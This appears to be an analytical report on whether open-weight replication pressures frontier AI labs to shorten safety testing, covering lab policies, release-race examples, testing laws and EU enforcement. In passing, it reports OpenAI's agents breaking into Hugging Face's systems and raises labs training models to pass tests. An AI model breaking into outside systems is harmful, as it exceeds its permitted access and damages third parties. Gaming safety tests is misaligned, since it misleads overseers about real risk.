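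Anthropic's policy comes closer than OpenAI's to the claim about open replication, because merely expecting an equivalent can change what Anthropic must do. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant lead", so it is unclear how close the equivalent has to be. Open models trail by two to seven months, and Anthropic could argue that this is close enough or that it is not.

These two promises do not set the length of testing for ordinary releases. Anthropic plans to keep its current protections against help with biological and chemical weapons whatever its competitors do. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in cases the promises do not cover. But the threshold for highly capable models may not be far off, given how much METR thinks Anthropic's progress has sped up.

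Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted any lab's safety commitments. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that Anthropic could have made the original policy conditional on other companies if it had meant that. The commenter accepted that Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but thought this revision was far larger than a refinement.

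### Google DeepMind's shared responsibility

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) says that some protections reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind had made the same statement in September 2025, so it was not a reaction to the models of spring 2026.

This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's change, but the passage does not say that Google DeepMind will do less if others do. It contains no trigger, so an open-weight release would not activate anything in it, although a powerful open model with weak safeguards is a good example of the problem. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Outsiders might not find out if a rival's model did influence a decision there.

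### How the policies explain changes in testing

In their policies, OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they changed how they test, and neither blames a rival. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it wanted automated evaluations that could keep up, with occasional slower and deeper studies. Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether it also needs a deeper study.

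In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

Neither account rules out competition as an underlying cause, since labs release models frequently in part to keep up with each other. But both show how testing can become lighter for each release without anyone deciding to cut it because of a particular competitor.

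### Public statements in 2026

In *2028*, its policy paper from May, Anthropic warns that close Chinese competition would cause haste. It says the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The warning is the statement closest to the claim about open replication, but the paper is about China and bears on open models only indirectly.

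In July, staff of several frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights the day before, but Willison writes that the signatories were concerned about intense competitive pressure combined with AI's growing role in AI research. That concern applies at least as much to closed labs as to open developers.

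In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but he also argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems. He wanted labs to take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. A chief executive who calls for this presumably thinks labs do not always take enough time now. Amodei also argued that coordination would let labs slow down without sacrificing commercial advantage, which implies that a lab slowing down alone would lose some.

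In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) blames commercial competition for the hurry, calling the race to the bottom "very real", and sets out principles for legislation. He rejects a general pause, partly by arguing that authoritarian states, including China, must not build powerful AI first.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on November 30 by proposing shared limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want labs to agree on how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also credits commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. It adds that countries have a growing stake in building the most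 capable systems.

OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The argument applies to any competitor, open or closed. The proposal does not define the first limit or the evidence a lab would need to pass it, so OpenAI has not yet committed to much.

Outside reporting mentions open developers more directly. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Mills writes that frontier labs must outpace their competitors to profit from that spending, which includes keeping customers from moving to cheaper open-weight providers. This supports the first part of the claim, that open models add to commercial pressure, but it does not show that any lab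 tested a model for less time as a result.

### Who benefits from the warnings

Closed labs stand to gain from rules that burden open developers, as Axios points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models erode their commercial advantage. A harsher opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The real AI doomsday scenario*, connects Amodei's warnings with Anthropic's plans for a stock-market listing.

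Amodei replied in July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". In the same reply, Anthropic agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. But regulatory capture can happen without a ban. A testing rule can favour closed labs if they can meet it cheaply and open developers cannot, and treating distillation as theft could discourage even open models made without it.

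Anthropic's support for rules that would bind it is a better answer. Axios reports that the company backed a stricter version of a Massachusetts safety bill than OpenAI did, one that would require independent tests of models every six months. But a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one, so its support is not conclusive.

The charge is harder to apply to OpenAI, because it publishes its own open model and told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness". It also signed a letter defending open weights, which Microsoft organised and 235 companies supported. Those companies have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Amazon rents out computing power and has since published an open model.

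These interests affect how far the labs' statements count as evidence for the claim. A lab that wants restrictions on its rivals has reason to exaggerate the pressure they create. Anthropic's remark that pressure from Chinese labs leads to less care comes from a paper that supports tighter chip controls, so the statement that most favours the claim is also among the most self-interested. But labs also have reason not to admit that they shortened a test because of a competitor, since customers and courts could use the admission against them. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that no tests were shortened.

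Statements that go against a lab's interest deserve more weight. Anthropic dropped its old commitment but wrote that less careful rivals had not yet forced it to, even though saying they had would have made the decision easier to justify.

### Actions that cost something

Almost any lab can say that it puts safety first. A delay that costs revenue is stronger evidence, but only to the extent that a less careful lab would have avoided the delay. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab would give up substantial revenue for safety. The examples below use invented probabilities to show how different kinds of evidence would change that estimate.

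| Evidence | Chance if the lab would give up revenue | Chance if it would not | New estimate that it would |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public promise to be careful | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| A costly delay with no business reason | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| A costly delay with a good business reason | 40% | 30% | 57% |

The last column is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. A delay that also makes business sense is only slightly stronger evidence than a promise.

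The clearest example of OpenAI accepting a competitive disadvantage came in August, when it announced that it had paused training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. The pause affected its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, among other work. If an independent open developer kept working in the meantime, OpenAI could lose up to 15% of a 93-day lead in those two weeks.

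The pause has other explanations. OpenAI had judged that Astra, then unreleased, posed a Critical cybersecurity risk, and the *Preparedness Framework* already required a halt at that level. If OpenAI had continued, it would have openly broken its own rule soon after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied that the new safeguards were a direct reaction to that incident alone. Still, it kept a written promise when it was inconvenient, weeks after Kimi K3 appeared.

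The pause did not clearly lengthen Astra's testing. OpenAI released the model 16 days after announcing the pause, before AISI had finished its tests. OpenAI's November post describes a pause in evaluation as well as training, so labs do not always spend a safety pause testing.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. Starting a training run late can reduce a lab's lead, so this is stronger evidence than an essay. But in Mills's report, the spokesperson does not say how long the delay lasted or what Anthropic lost by it. Anthropic would also want better security even if it cared only about profit, because security protects the weights from theft. And a delay before pre-training shows little about how long Anthropic tests a model after training it.

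Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but writes that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. When the government withdrew Fable and Mythos in June, the company clearly did not choose the delay.

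Actions that harm a lab's own interests can also support the idea that competition reduces caution. Anthropic must have known that dropping its promise to pause would damage its reputation for safety, and it did so anyway. This suggests that it valued the freedom to keep going, perhaps because it expected rivals to keep going too. It could also have decided that the old policy was unworkable.

### What staff say anonymously

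For the November article, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees who understood the risks also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

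Insiders can know things that official statements leave out, and a source who owns shares in the company has a financial reason not to alarm its customers. But worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones, and some may hope to influence an internal argument they are losing. Not all of Mills's sources worked at the two companies, and readers can't tell which had seen the test results.

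The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" avoid some of these problems because they are named and far more numerous. But they include senior executives, whose views are hard to separate from their companies' interests. The signatories also ask for help with pacing in general and do not describe how anyone tested a particular model.

The fear about profits concerns what executives might do next. So far the sources mostly describe restraint, since both companies have struggled to make their strongest models safe enough to release. This restraint, like Anthropic's long internal use of its models, is evidence against the idea that open rivals force quick releases. A source could give much stronger evidence that competition shortens testing by describing a particular test, how long managers had planned for it and which competitor made them shorten it. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times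 in 2025 came closest to doing this.

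## Would required testing remove the pressure?

A minimum testing period can stop labs from racing each other to release if it covers every developer that could release first. A law can commit both labs in a preemption game to a later release date, which neither can do alone. As of late 2026, few rules set such a period, and proposals for stricter laws differ in which developers they would cover.

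### A minimum in the two-lab example

In the race between two identical labs, undercutting brought the first release forward to 1.8 months and left each lab with 10. If a law made both labs test for at least three months, the first to release would get about 22.7 and the other would still get 10. With an even chance of being first, each lab would expect about 16.3.

| Minimum testing period | First release | Expected harm left in the first model | Lab A expects | Lab B expects |
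|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 months | 41 | 10 | 10 |
| Three months for both | 3 months | 22 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 4.6 months for both | 4.6 months | 10 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Three months for A only | Just under 3 months | 22 | 10 | 22.7 |

A one-month minimum would change nothing, because both labs already test for longer. Any minimum between 1.8 and about 9.9 months would leave both better off than racing, so labs in this position should welcome a rule that covers them both.

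In the last row, B is an open developer and the rule covers only the closed lab, A. B can release just before A's three months are up. A gets 10, as in the race, but misses the gain it would get from a rule covering both. B also tests for longer than in the race, because it no longer risks A releasing first. This depends on B having a reason to test. If B bore only a tenth of the harm from its model, it would publish immediately, with or without the rule.

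A one-sided rule can make the closed lab, A, worse off if the open developer keeps to its own schedule. If an open equivalent is due after two and a half months, A would normally release just before then and get 19. Under a rule requiring three months of testing, A comes second and gets 10. If the open model is due in month 4, the rule makes no difference to A, which would have tested for more than three months anyway.

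In practice, open developers seem to lag far enough behind closed labs that a short minimum testing period would not let them catch up. The shortest lag in Raschka's comparison was the 64 days between Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic had tested Fable 5.1 for four more weeks, it would still have been 36 days ahead of Moonshot, and further ahead if Moonshot had needed to copy Fable 5.1. But OpenAI released Astra only two days after Fable 5.1, so Anthropic would have lost first place under a rule that exempted OpenAI. With a minimum of a few weeks, then, the pressure on a closed lab depends more on whether the rule covers its closed rivals than on whether it covers open developers. The main reason to cover open developers is the danger of their own models.

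### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 is a transparency law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with laws in New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. On that description, a lab could comply by testing for a week and disclosing what it had done. The publicity might discourage such short testing, but the law alone would not stop the race.

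According to *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (lifearchitect, 2026), a US executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of frontier models' cyber capabilities before release, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later without going through it. The government had helped test the model's safeguards, however, so Fable 5 did receive some outside testing.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act applies to any company offering a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act exempts open developers from some of its other duties, but not for systemic-risk models, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

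The finished *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign must submit a safety report on a systemic-risk model before its release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but Paul, Weiss warns in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and access to their models.

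The Code also comes closest to setting a minimum testing period. Under an appendix quoted by miclchen, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Outside evaluators have often had much less. In miclchen's list, which an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, apparently the longest documented access among recent models. The labs' own staff may have tested for longer, but giving every outside evaluator 20 business days would be a large change.

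### Proposals for mandatory testing

In June Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

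In July Anthropic described the same idea as testing for all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities. The difference in wording matters for open replication because distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. A distilled model could therefore match a frontier model and still fall below a computing threshold. A capability threshold would cover it, but someone would first have to test the model briefly to find out whether it meets the threshold.

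OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory rules based on capability, including evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. At the time, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would apply to the most advanced models and that negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a leading Democrat's October plan to involve federal testers.

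A House draft from June would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If the requirement covers only those four, it misses every Chinese open developer. Twice-yearly audits also fit poorly with release dates, since Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also override state AI laws for three years, which could weaken California's disclosure duties. Amodei instead wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to.

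Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered rule for open models, in which developers of more dangerous models need stronger evidence that they can control the risks before they publish the weights. Some of the most downloaded open models are about 400 times larger than others, so one rule for all of them would be either too weak or wasteful. But a tiered rule that delays only open models also lengthens the lead of closed labs, by a month for each month of required testing if replication is independent.

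The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving closed labs a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, when they cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The effect on testing would depend on how the schedule set deadlines. If a lab had to publish weights six months after its closed release, testing the closed model for longer wouldn't shorten its lead, just as with copying. If the deadline were a fixed calendar date, every month of testing would shorten the lead by a month.

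### The 60 to 90 day wait

In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a significantly more capable model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This is not a minimum testing period, because the lab could still sell the model to the public on the first day.

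The wait is meant to slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestone by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

The proposal could still affect testing indirectly, by making an unreleased model less useful to the lab. In the single-lab calculation, internal use worth 3 units a month lengthened the test from 3.2 to 3.9 months. Suppose all that value comes from research on the next model. A 90-day wait would remove that value for three months, but the lab would still be testing when the wait ended and would keep testing until 3.9 months. A four-month wait would outlast the test, so the lab would release after 3.2 months. Amodei would let an agency extend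 the wait substantially, so a long extension might need to come with a separate minimum testing period.

### Developers abroad and small developers

A national law can do little to constrain a foreign developer that only publishes model weights. It can apply to the company's paid service, or to local firms that host the model, but people can still download the weights from elsewhere. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users abroad. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight.

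Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese government would have to agree. It thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Until testing is global, a testing law in the United States would leave some dangerous models untested, but it could still stop American labs from racing each other. Judging by the lags measured so far, a few weeks of testing would not let Chinese open developers overtake them. Lifland argues that a slowdown lasting years would need an international agreement, because the American lead is much shorter than that.

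Small developers would find required tests harder to afford, because much of a test's cost doesn't depend on the size of the company. At the prices EquiStamp quoted, twenty unpublished software flaws for a cybersecurity test would cost $1 million to $2 million. Anthropic earned that much in less than half an hour in the third quarter, but the bill could exceed a university group's whole training budget.

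Exemptions can help, and Amodei says that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). But a developer that gives away a frontier model may have little revenue, so a revenue exemption could exempt the kind of model that worries regulators. An exemption based on capability, with public money for the tests, would suit open developers better.

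### When labs agree among themselves

The two labs in the example could also get 18.5 each by agreeing to test for 4.6 months. American antitrust law makes that risky, because rivals who agree to delay their products may be restraining trade. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together. By calling this "moat-digging", the administration implied that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. According to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

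Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them, the most common answer was that existing law is enough but official guidance would help. The Justice Department could, for instance, say in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

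Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The Court rejected public safety as a defence for engineers who had agreed not to compete on price. Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have several legal ways to work together on safety.

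Sharing test methods is much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, but the dates are what matter in the preemption game. Even a lawful agreement would bind only the labs that joined. A required testing minimum also covers unwilling labs, without any lab having to negotiate its release date with a competitor.

### Filling a fixed period

A lab can wait three months before release and still test poorly. In the example, if it puts in half the effort each month, 47 units of expected harm remain, more than the 41 that remain when labs race and test for only 1.8 months. A lab could easily reduce its effort this way if it needs its testers for the next model.

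A fixed period can also favour tests that fit within it. According to miclchen, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time. Twenty business days might have been enough, but a legal minimum can become the normal schedule, and a team that needs six weeks then has to argue for an exception.

Lawmakers could require a safety result instead of a number of days of testing. Suppose the law in the example allowed release once expected harm fell to 22. A lab that tested twice as efficiently could release its model after a month and a half, and the model would be just as safe as one that had needed three months of testing. Labs would then compete to test faster, which is useful unless they do it by training models to pass the tests. But expected harm is hard to measure. Lifland thinks disputes over blocking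 releases are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but still supports giving the government the power to block a release.

Liability affects how seriously a lab uses the required testing time. Amodei argues that complying with a testing law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz agrees. In the single-lab calculation, excusing the lab from half the harm would make it want to stop testing 1.4 months sooner. It might then test only as much as the law requires. Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside labs with roughly the same access as employees, so they could notice if a reported test had not really been done. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

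### What open release contributes to safety

Required testing also delays any benefits of an open model. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that labs offer some researchers special access for work on defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. These academics can use open models without asking a lab for access, as Hugging Face did to investigate its breach.

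Anthropic disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wants to settle the question by testing each model. Testing is a reasonable way to assess a particular danger, such as help with pathogens, but it is harder to test for benefits that appear only after thousands of people have studied and adapted a model. A regulator that counts measured dangers but not the benefits of future research will tend to hold back too many open models.

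Much also depends on what the developer has to prove. If it must show that users cannot remove the safeguards, hardly any capable open model would pass. If it must show that the model lacks a dangerous ability even after hostile retraining, it could pass by leaving the relevant material out of the training data, as Moonshot tried to do. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face says that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions. Users of an open model build that system after release, so even a long test before release can't cover it.

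### Enforcement so far

The EU has had formal powers over general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The unit responsible had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

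The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies worldwide received them. That is nearly one company for each member of staff. No fine is publicly known, and nobody has shown that the new powers have led any lab to test for longer.

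A fine deters a lab only if it exceeds what the lab gains by breaking the rule. In the two-lab example with a three-month minimum, a lab that secretly releases a few days early gets about 22.7 instead of 16.3. The penalty must be worth more than 6.3 units to deter it, or about 12.7 if the regulator catches only half of the offenders. The largest fine, 3% of a year's turnover, would be about $2 billion at the pace of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Five weeks of delay would cost about the same, using the rough estimate of $1.7 billion a month, so the fine might not deter a lab that expected to gain more than that from an early release.

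The EU can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as a Commission spokesman stressed in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing the European market would hurt a closed lab much more than a fine would. Such a power can work quickly. After the American order against Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide within 90 minutes, according to lifearchitect. No government can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a testing rule for open models has to take effect before they are published.
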